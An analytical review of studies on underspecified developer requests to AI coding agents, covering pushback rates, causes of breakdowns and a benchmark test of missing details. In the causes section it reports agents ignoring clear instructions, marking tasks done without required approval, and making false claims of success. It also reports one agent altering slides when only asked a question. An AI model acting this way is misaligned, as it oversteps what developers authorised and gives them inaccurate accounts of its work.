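Two researchers checked the model by labelling 400 messages themselves. Their agreement averaged 0.67 (Cohen's kappa), and they settled differences by discussion. Averaged over the 20 labels, 77% of the labels the model applied were correct, and it applied 85% of those it should have. The 85% figure is probably too high, because the researchers drew 20 messages for each label, presumably from those the model had given that label. Such a sample would seldom include messages where the model had missed a rare label.

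The messages varied greatly in length, with 33.8% at 50 characters or fewer and 9.0% at more than 1,000. Pasted logs explain many of the long ones, as the median message with a log had 718 characters. Some of the short ones only told the assistant to continue or confirmed that a fix had worked. But messages that managed the session like this made up 11.5% of the total, so at least 66% of the short messages had another purpose. One developer wrote "Nope, still gray." and relied on the earlier conversation for everything else.

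A short message can be complete. "Read architecture.md for context then fully implement" has just over 50 characters, but the file it names may contain pages of requirements. More than a quarter of the messages were in Chinese or Japanese, which need fewer characters than English for the same request. SpecStory also doesn't reliably save images or references to code, so a request sent with a screenshot may look less complete in its records than it did to the assistant. A long message can also be underspecified, for example if a developer pastes a log without saying what they want.

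Tang and colleagues say the communication they observed was underspecified, but they measured only its length and intent, not how often it was underspecified.

### Requirements that arrive over several messages

Their main finding is that developers practise "progressive specification". A developer gives the assistant a rough goal, looks at the result, and then adds or changes requirements over several messages instead of describing the whole task at the start. Requests to change existing code outnumbered requests for something new by more than four to one. Messages that redirected the assistant made up 0.7% of opening messages and 8.4% of later ones.

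*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study by many of the same researchers, describes a session in which this happened. A developer building a page of trending memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader moves down the page. The developer then asked, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" They had evidently expected separate pages with a way to move between them, but said so only after seeing the result. The researchers attribute the problem to an underspecified request, though others might blame the agent, because "paginate" ordinarily means dividing something into pages.

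A vague message takes seconds to write, and if the assistant guesses correctly, the developer avoids diagnosing a fault or settling the details. If it guesses wrongly, the developer can add what was missing. *Programming by Chat* contrasts these messages with bug reports to other people, where a detailed description shows competence and respect for the reader's time.

As in the ChatGPT conversations, some follow-up requests came from new requirements, not from gaps in the original request. One developer asked, "Can we convert back to cmdliner?", presumably after trying an alternative to that library. Another had just added a field to their server code and wanted the web page to match. Someone who builds a website one piece at a time will also send many requests to change existing code, and each may be clear.

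The percentages also describe long sessions better than typical ones. Of the 11,579 sessions, 6,715 (58%) had three messages or fewer, but these short sessions contributed only about 14% of the messages, judging by the label shares the paper reports separately for short and long sessions. In short sessions, 12.8% of messages asked for something new, compared with 4.7% in longer ones. Many developers in short sessions may have described a small task adequately and got what they wanted. But some will have given up, and others continued the same task in a new chat, which the researchers found was common.

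Developers did provide some details at the start. Opening messages averaged 1,003 characters, about twice as long as later messages, and more often supplied background or set rules such as "only analyze; do not modify the code". Some developers had the assistant write a plan to a file and then told it to work from that file, so the request was short because the specification was in the file.

### Vague requesters in SWE-chat

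*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of sessions with more independent agents, most of them run from the command line. The sessions come from public GitHub projects whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that records sessions and links them to the code the developer then committed, or saved to the project's history. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, with more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million agent actions. Claude Code accounts for about 69% of the sessions.

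A language model read a summary of each session and assigned the developer one of four personas. An "expert nitpicker" has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work precisely. A "vague requester" describes the task broadly, leaves many decisions to the agent and doesn't correct its work in detail. A "mind changer" changes the goal during the session, and "other" covers the rest. Expert nitpickers were the most common.

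Baumann and colleagues chart the share of vague requesters but don't state the figure. Their other figures give a range for "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Expert nitpickers led 36.7% of these sessions and mind changers led 4.6%, which leaves 58.7% for vague requesters and "other" combined. If nitpickers were the largest of the four groups, vague requesters and "other" each led at most 36.7%, so vague requesters led at least 22%. Vibe coding made up 41% of all sessions, and the share of vague requesters may be different in the rest.

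This range would be a poor estimate of how often requests are underspecified, because the personas describe a developer's behaviour over a whole session. A developer might ask for "a settings page" and then spend ten messages correcting its layout. The first request left out a lot, but the model would probably label the developer an expert nitpicker because the corrections are precise and the goal is stable. Progressive specification could therefore be counted as the opposite of vagueness.

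The instructions can also make a clear request look vague. Under them, the model should choose "vague requester" if the developer mostly wrote short commands or confirmations, or picked from options. That rule would cover a developer who wrote a thorough description and then typed "continue" eight times.

The labels aren't very accurate either. Two people independently labelled 90 sessions and agreed on 79% of them, and the chosen model matched the final human labels for 69 of 100 sessions. Baumann and colleagues warn readers not to take the model's labels at face value. Researchers have since examined the content of 718 SWE-chat prompts, which is a more direct way to look for missing details.

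### Few questions and many corrections

Agents seldom asked about important details that developers left out. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and everything the agent does in response. Agents asked more often when the prompt called for writing code (6.8% of turns) than when it was about understanding or testing code (2.7%). These figures appear to count uses of a special tool for asking the developer questions, so they might not include questions at the end of ordinary replies.

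An agent that rarely asks clarifying questions may be getting clear requests, or it may be guessing. A wrong guess often wastes little time, because the median Claude Code turn took about 20 seconds and the developer can then correct it.

Baumann and colleagues report that developers pushed back in 45.7% of Claude Code turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that it had failed. They interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

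This doesn't mean that half of the prompts were underspecified. A correction can have at least three causes, and the instructions for labelling SWE-chat put all of them in the same category:

| Example of a correction in the instructions | Likely reason for it |
|---|---|
| "actually the API uses POST not GET" | The developer hadn't mentioned a fact |
| "I said X not Y" | The agent misread or ignored the request |
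| "on second thought, skip the tests" | The developer changed their mind |

Only the first of these suggests that the original prompt was incomplete, and even then the agent might have been able to find the fact in the project's code.

Reading the whole exchange doesn't always show whether a prompt was underspecified. In another session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the proportions of the slides. The developer replied, "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape". The agent hadn't been told about this requirement and wouldn't have made the change if it had. But the developer had only asked a question, so the agent could have answered it and left the slides alone. The developer may also have decided on landscape for the whole presentation only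 after seeing the alternative. The researchers blamed the agent for doing more than the developer had asked.

The rate of pushback is also uncertain. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, classified the prompts. It agreed with the final human labels on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 cases, but chose the right category in only 67. When in doubt, it was instructed to lean towards pushback if the prompt contained words such as "wrong" or "broken", but a developer may use those words to report a bug that the agent did not cause.

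Pushback was especially common in prompts about user interfaces, at 74%. This may be because people can judge a layout much more easily than describe one in advance. If so, asking the developer for a complete description wouldn't help much, and showing them a draft would be a reasonable way to find out what they want.

Frequent corrections didn't usually mean the session failed. Another language model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. But a developer who abandons the agent's work entirely may never commit the log, so the collection probably lacks some of the worst sessions.

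### Unclear instructions and ignored ones

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, from May 2026, comes closest to separating the possible causes. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, in code editors and on the command line. Tang and colleagues define misalignment as cases where the agent fails to do what the developer asked, or misunderstands what they meant, and the developer corrects it or pushes back. This excludes wrong guesses that the developer silently fixed or never noticed.

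GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes of misalignment. In a second pass, it removed those that the quoted messages didn't support, which left 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. They also found that the model had missed few episodes in a sample of 30 sessions.

GPT-5.4 then assigned each episode one cause, or occasionally two:

| Cause | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
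|---|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't follow a clear instruction | 36.5% | 30.0% | 48.5% |
| The log doesn't reveal the cause | 26.9% | 29.0% | 22.9% |
| The instruction was underspecified | 15.4% | 17.7% | 11.2% |
| The agent acted before checking the project | 11.1% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.5% | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| The agent lost track of the earlier conversation | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
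| The agent's habits overrode a stated preference | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

Agents that ignored clear instructions caused more than twice as many episodes as underspecified instructions did. For example, some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required. More detailed requests wouldn't have prevented these failures, because the instructions were already clear.

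The cause is unknown for more than a quarter of the episodes. Of the rest, underspecified instructions account for 21% and ignored instructions for 50%. If underspecified instructions had caused every unexplained episode, their share of the total would rise from 15% to 42%. That is unlikely, since many of the unexplained episodes were faulty code or false claims of success, where the log didn't show what had gone wrong.

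These labels were among the least reliable in the study. People can reasonably disagree, for example, over whether "paginate" was clear. Two people independently labelled 100 episodes and chose the same causes in 65% of them, and GPT-5.4 matched their final labels in 72%. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GPT-5.4 on the cause about 60% of the time.

The study counts misalignment only when the developer pushes back, which probably also skews its results towards ignored instructions. Developers are likely to complain when the agent ignores an instruction, but if they realise that their own request was vague, they may just add the missing detail. In the second pass, GPT-5.4 discarded about 2,700 claims that the agent had misread the developer's intention, because the quotes included no correction from the developer. Most of these claims may have been wrong, but this step would also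 have removed any cases where the agent filled a gap in the request badly and the developer didn't complain.

The 15.4% is a share of breakdowns, so it can't be compared directly with the 28% of ChatGPT prompts that lacked information. It amounts to roughly 2,480 episodes, so at most about 12% of sessions contain one. The study also reports 13.2 episodes of misalignment per 100 developer messages in editors and 5.1 on the command line. Multiplying these by the shares in the table gives the rate at which underspecified instructions led to visible breakdowns, about 2.3 episodes per 100 messages in editors and 0.6 on the command line.

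These rates are low partly because they count only gaps that the agent filled wrongly and the developer mentioned, not details that the agent recovered from the code or choices that the developer was happy with.

A comparison with SWE-chat shows that the measured rate of problems depends heavily on the definition. Most of the study's command-line sessions came from SWE-chat's April 2026 version, in which developers pushed back in 41% of turns, about eight times the study's misalignment rate. The study can count several complaints as one episode, and it told GPT-5.4 to record only problems that materially held the developer up. The pushback figure also includes changes of mind, which don't show whether the agent had followed the original request.

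In 90.5% of the breakdowns, the developer lost time or lost trust in the agent, but the project wasn't damaged. This helps explain why developers keep sending brief requests, although it is less reassuring for agents that work unattended for hours.

### Cursor's benchmark of short requests

Cursor's engineers write much shorter requests than those in public benchmarks, according to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). In CursorBench, an internal benchmark based on the engineers' sessions, task descriptions have a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it was compared with. Yet the tasks are bigger, with a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual.

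In one task, an engineer reported that a scoring job had succeeded on its second and third attempts but still ended with an error message that all three had failed. The engineer pointed the agent to 35 lines of code and the production logs, and asked for a fix. The request didn't identify the cause, but finding it was the agent's job. The cause was a bug in a tool that converts the code before it runs, which left an old error in memory between attempts. The request was terse, but it described the fault, implied the correct behaviour and showed the agent where to look, so a competent developer could have started work from it.

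Jain (2026) writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that most developer requests are "underspecified enough to admit many valid approaches", but gives no count. This standard is loose, since the developer may be happy with any of those approaches.

These claims come from Cursor, which sells a coding assistant and uses CursorBench to show how good the models it trains are. Outsiders can't inspect the benchmark. Jain calls the task descriptions "intentionally short", so the company may have favoured brief requests when choosing tasks. The median of 390 characters may be lower than the median for everything Cursor's engineers type, and their habits may differ from those of its customers.

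### Whose sessions reach the logs

The three academic studies share much of their data. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 72% of the sessions came from SpecStory files and 28% from SWE-chat. The researchers collected the SpecStory files eight weeks after those for *Programming by Chat*, using the same method, so most of the editor sessions are probably the same in both studies. If all three studies find that developers often correct their assistants, this is partly because the studies use many of the same conversations.

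All the sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to use a logging tool. These developers are probably more interested in AI assistants than most, and may be better at judging what an assistant can work out. Companies' private code is largely absent. A few contributors also have a large influence. After duplicates were removed, one developer accounted for 444 SpecStory sessions, nearly 4% of the collection. Entire's own project supplied about 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat.

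In *Programming by Chat*, 67.3% of projects had only one contributor, and the median project had 15 commits over four days of activity. Small, new projects like these contain little code from which an assistant could infer the developer's preferences, and they often have no written requirements. This should make missing details harder to recover than in an established product. But someone working alone on a hobby project can accept almost any reasonable result, while a company's developer may have to satisfy customers, colleagues and existing rules. So the assistant may be free to decide more of the details that a hobbyist leaves out, though the logs don't show which effect is larger.

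## What do real requests to coding agents contain, and which missing details matter?

Kim and colleagues examined 718 requests from SWE-chat, each the first message of a developer's session with a coding agent. In 88% of them, the developer described only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with incidental information such as a link. The researchers then cut 381 benchmark tasks down to the same categories of information and gave them to seven models. On average, the models solved 40.4% of the shortened tasks, compared with 46.8% of the originals. Most of the missing categories made little difference, but leaving out the desired behaviour made agents fail noticeably more often.

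### How 5,851 sessions yielded 718 requests

Kim and colleagues took the first message from each of the 5,851 sessions in an early version of SWE-chat, to match SWE-bench, which gives an agent one description and no further conversation. From these, they selected the 1,589 messages that the dataset labels as requests to create new code or debug code.

Developers hadn't written most of these messages. After reading them, the researchers removed 871 (55%):

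| Reason for removing the message | Messages |
|---|---|
| An AI system had written it | 542 |
| A tool had inserted or wrapped the text | 273 |
| It was a template of unknown origin, or only a link or command | 56 |

Of the 542 AI-written messages, 523 were plans from Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent proposes changes before making them. These plans can be long and detailed, so treating them as the developer's own words would overstate how much developers specify. Baumann and colleagues excluded tool-inserted messages when they sorted SWE-chat's prompts by topic, but they identified those messages by formatting tags, which plans may lack.

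The selection probably also removed some of the vaguest requests, because Kim and colleagues left out prompts labelled "other". The model that labelled SWE-chat's prompts saw each one without the surrounding conversation, and could label it "other" if its purpose was unclear. Baumann and colleagues show one prompt that got this label because it lacked context. Nearly a third of all prompts in the September version are labelled "other". Kim and colleagues also left out requests to explain, test or reorganise code, so their figures describe only bug fixes and new features.

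### What counts as a problem statement

The 718 requests consist of 427 bug fixes and 291 feature requests. GPT-5.4 sorted the text of each request into categories based on GitHub's issue templates:

| Category | Used for | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Bug fixes | The problem or task, with any output or error messages |
| Problem statement | Features | The proposed change or desired behaviour |
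| Desired behaviour | Bug fixes | What should have happened instead |
| Reproduction steps | Bug fixes | Steps or code that trigger the bug |
| Environment | Bug fixes | Operating system and software versions |
| Motivation | Features | The current problem or limitation |
| Additional information | Both | Anything else, such as links and dates |

A request with only a problem statement can contain a lot of information. Error messages count as part of the problem statement, so a developer who writes "fix this" and pastes a 60-line stack trace has given only a problem statement. Feature requests have no separate category for desired behaviour, because the description of the feature already covers it.

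The published sorting instructions required GPT-5.4 to put each line of text in exactly one category. Suppose a developer types, "Saving an empty form crashes the page, it should show a warning." This line gives both the problem and the desired behaviour, but GPT-5.4 can put it in only one category, so the other counts as missing. If the same rule applied to developers' prompts, it probably lowered the figures for those prompts more than the benchmark's, because issue writers often put the desired behaviour on its own line under a heading.

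Human annotators checked a sample of the SWE-chat requests and found 93.2% of the category assignments fully appropriate. They may have missed this problem, because they checked whether the text in each category matched its definition, and the definition of a bug's problem statement includes "the task to address". That could cover an instruction like "make it show a warning instead". The remaining 6.8% of assignments is also a large share compared with categories that appear in only 3% to 9% of requests.

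### What developers wrote

| Share of requests that contain the category | Developers' bug fixes | Benchmark bug fixes | Developers' feature requests | Benchmark feature requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | – | – |
| Reproduction steps | 8.9% | 66.9% | – | – |
| Environment | 3.3% | 25.9% | – | – |
| Motivation | – | – | 8.9% | 96.1% |
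| Additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% | 29.6% | 53.4% |

The benchmark columns cover 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Of these tasks, 7% had nothing beyond a problem statement and additional information, compared with 88% of developers' requests. The shares with nothing beyond a problem statement were 2.5% and 64.2%, respectively. Benchmark tasks contained 2.9 categories on average, compared with 1.4 for developers' requests.

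Kim and colleagues say in their introduction that only 5% of real prompts state the desired behaviour or motivation. But the percentages in the table give 7% overall, or about 23 of the 427 bug fixes and 26 of the 291 feature requests.

Benchmark tasks are more complete than ordinary GitHub issues, so comparing developers' prompts with them exaggerates the gap between prompts and issues. Of the 1,229 tasks, 729 came from SWE-Bench Pro, whose paid writers had filled gaps in the original issues. Kim and colleagues also combined its problem statements with its lists of requirements, which describe the behaviour that the hidden tests check. In Chaparro's study of ordinary bug reports, 35.2% stated the expected behaviour and 51.4% gave steps to reproduce the fault. Developers' prompts still include these details far less often, although the two studies used different rules for labelling them.

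Developers also have less reason to give an agent some of these details, such as the Python version, because it can check them itself.

Other details arrive in later messages. In a further study that drew on SWE-chat, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, had a language model write task descriptions from different parts of the conversation. They compared each description with a list of requirements drawn up from the whole conversation and the finished code:

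| What the model could use | 20 tasks done in one session | 34 tasks spread over several sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The first message | 49% of requirements | 26% of requirements |
| The whole conversation | 78% | 75% |

For single-session tasks, descriptions based on the first message covered roughly two-thirds as many requirements as descriptions based on the whole conversation. For other tasks, they covered roughly one-third as many. Even the whole-conversation descriptions missed about a quarter of the requirements, which Lu and colleagues attribute to strict grading and to listed items that didn't call for any code.

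Many of the later requirements weren't gaps in the original request, though. When Lu and colleagues classified what developers did in later sessions, 36.8% of the labels were for adding new behaviour, 27.6% for changing or replacing an earlier requirement, and 18.4% for clarifying conditions. Their method also counts agent suggestions that the developer approved, some of which the developer may not have had in mind at the start. The tasks were also fairly large, with at least 100 changed lines of non-test code, and people are less likely to know every requirement of a large task in advance.

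### Why length is a poor measure of completeness

Developers' requests contained half as many categories as benchmark tasks but were not much shorter. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for tasks in the four public benchmarks Kim and colleagues examined.

A few pasted logs can raise the mean length a lot but hardly affect the median. If nine developers write 100 characters each and a tenth pastes a log of 13,000, the ten requests have a mean of about 1,400 characters and a median of 100. This helps explain why Cursor, which compared medians, reported a much larger difference for its own benchmark, though it had also deliberately kept its task descriptions short.

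A text's length also doesn't indicate what information it contains. A long stack trace can show exactly where a program crashed but not what the program should have done.

Kim and colleagues cite length as evidence that their shortened benchmark tasks are realistic, because these average 1,417 characters, almost the same as developers' requests. But the similarity could be a coincidence. One task is a single sentence asking for a `skip-checks` option for Django's `runserver` command, so others must be much longer than average, and their text may be quite different from what a developer would type or paste.

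### One bug report at five levels of detail

One of the shortened tasks is about Sphinx, a tool that builds documentation. It reads, "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by a warning that the glossary already contains the term "mysql". In the table below, the first row describes this task, and the other rows are invented to show what each category could add:

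| What the request contains | Text added at this level |
|---|---|
| Problem statement | The instruction and the warning |
| + Desired behaviour | "MySQL" and "mysql" should count as separate terms |
| + Reproduction steps | Put both terms in a glossary and build the documentation |
| + Environment | The versions of Sphinx and Python |
| + Additional information | A link to the project where it happened |

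The problem statement alone is enough for an agent to find the code that compares glossary terms. The agent could make the comparison case-sensitive, so that Sphinx accepts both terms, or it could merge the two entries and remove the warning. The second row of the table shows which change the writer wants, although most engineers would probably have guessed.

An agent with the code could work out most of the other details. It can write a small glossary with both terms to trigger the warning and check which versions are installed.

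Additional information can be trivial. In another shortened task, about the plotting library Matplotlib, the additional information is a note asking a particular contributor to take a look.

### How much the shorter requests lowered success

Kim and colleagues needed tasks that contained every category, so that they could remove any of them. Only 302 of the 1,229 tasks had them all in their original text. Another 101, all bug reports, lacked only the environment, so the researchers added it from the software container the agent would work in. They removed 22 of these 403 tasks after a quality check, which left 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

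GPT-5.4 sorted the text of each task by category and rewrote it in the casual style of real prompts, keeping code and error messages unchanged. For the main test, about three-quarters of the tasks had only a problem statement and the rest also had additional information, in line with developers' requests. Each model worked through a simple command-line agent, with up to 100 steps per task and three separate runs:

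| Model | Original tasks solved | Shortened tasks solved | Change for bug fixes (points) | Change for features (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 | −0.5 |
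| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

The solve rate dropped by 6.4 percentage points on average, with drops of 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for features. The models solved about 86% as many shortened tasks as original ones. The agents needed little extra work to do this. Six of the seven models cost more to run on the shortened tasks, but only by 6.2% on average.

The 86% compares total numbers of solved tasks, so the share of originally solved tasks that stayed solved may differ. An agent may fail a task it had solved before and solve one it had failed, partly by chance. Still, the totals would have fallen much further if a complete description were usually necessary.

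The loss was far smaller than in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, where hiding up to three categories cut success from 43.8% to 23.7%. They often hid error information, whereas Kim and colleagues always kept the problem statement, including any error messages. The two experiments also used different models and rewrote the issues differently.

Garg, Steenhoek and Huang had already rewritten benchmark issues as realistic queries in *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025). They argue that existing benchmarks overestimate agents, especially at fixing bugs. But according to Kim and colleagues, these rewrites changed several properties of each request at once, making it hard to tell which change mattered.

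### Which categories mattered

Kim and colleagues therefore removed one category at a time, using four of the seven models. These are the average success rates for the 192 bug fixes:

| What the request still contained | Average success |
|---|---|
| Everything, in the original wording | 56% |
| Everything, in a casual style | 56% |
| Without additional information | 54% |
| Also without the environment | 55% |
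| Also without reproduction steps | 54% |
| Also without desired behaviour (only the problem statement) | 46% |

Removing the first three categories together lowered performance by 1.8 points. Also removing the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points, and this drop was statistically significant for all four models.

Kim and colleagues tested some other combinations on the two DeepSeek models, and the results suggest that the order of removal made little difference. The order could have mattered if, for example, reproduction steps seemed useless only because the desired behaviour was still there. With everything except the desired behaviour, V4 Pro solved about 51% of the bugs and V4 Flash about 49%. With only the problem statement, they solved 48% and 45%. So the other three categories together added about 3 points to a bare problem statement, while the desired behaviour alone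 added 7.5 to 8.5.

Reproduction steps may still be useful. When the researchers removed them, the confidence intervals were wide enough to include a loss of roughly 3 to 8 points, depending on the model. Some bugs may be impossible to find without the steps, even if the average barely changes. The problem statement may also describe enough of what happened for an agent to reproduce the fault itself.

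The test's design partly determined the result for environment details. In roughly half of the 192 bug fixes, the researchers had copied those details from the container, where the agent could look them up. The result doesn't apply to a user whose bug appears only on a different operating system from the agent's.

The estimated effect of removing desired behaviour may be too high, because part of it may come from SWE-Bench Pro's requirement lists. For bug fixes, a line such as "the function must return an empty list" fits the definition of desired behaviour, so removing that category probably removed many of the requirements too. The people who wrote these lists had seen the hidden tests and the reference solution, so they knew more than an ordinary user would. At least 45% of the 381 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, and the researchers report only one combined result for both benchmarks.

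The same lists may help explain why success on feature requests fell so little. For features, the problem statement includes what the new code must do, and the researchers never removed that part. A "problem statement only" request could therefore still contain most of the requirements, which is much more than a developer provides by typing "add a dark mode".

Removing the motivation from feature requests lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. V4 Flash was the only model with a significant drop of its own (7.1 points), and one of the two tests of the average effect fell just short of significance. Kim and colleagues recommend that users explain why they want a feature, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for stating the desired behaviour. Their motivation category also includes the limitation of the current software, which helps to show what needs to change.

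The kind of information developers added mattered more than the amount. Bug reports with a problem statement and desired behaviour had a success rate 3.8 to 6.1 points higher than those with a problem statement and additional information. Casual wording had no consistent effect.

### How well the shortened tasks represent real requests

The shortened tasks may still be clearer than what developers type. Each one keeps the problem statement from an issue that covered nearly every category, and the people who wrote such issues were probably careful. The Sphinx task, for example, includes the fact that different capitalisation causes the error. A user who had seen only the warning might not know that. Kim and colleagues matched the categories in developers' requests, but a category can be present and still be vague. Even "The export is broken" counts as a problem statement. If real problem statements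 are vaguer, success would fall by more than 6.4 points.

The agents may also have memorised some solutions, because the tasks come from public projects, which Jain notes end up in models' training data. An agent that recognises a Django task could supply a missing detail from memory, but not for a company's private code.

However, a user might have accepted some of the solutions counted as failures. An agent given a shorter task description has more reasonable options, but the hidden tests still accept only some of them, so they are more likely to reject a valid solution.

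The agents in the experiment also had only one description to work from and could not ask questions. Developers usually see the result and can correct it. Of the tasks that Lu and colleagues reconstructed from real sessions, 87.6% drew on something the developer wrote after the first message. If these developers leave out the desired behaviour, they may only have to send another message, rather than have the task fail. An agent that works overnight without supervision is in conditions closer to those of the experiment.

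Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models available, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Their results are mixed on whether better models need less detail. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored highest on the original tasks, lost 8.0 points, while MiniMax M3, which scored lowest, lost 4.0. Models lost between 10% and 16% of their original scores, and the best model had no clear advantage. But in both the DeepSeek and MiMo families, the larger model lost a smaller share of its score.

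Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cursor's use of the newer model Claude Fable 5, reports that the model did so well on Cursor's ambiguous tasks that the team became suspicious of the results. This suggests stronger models can handle brief requests well. But Anthropic sells the model, and a high score on brief requests doesn't show how much better it would have done with more detail.
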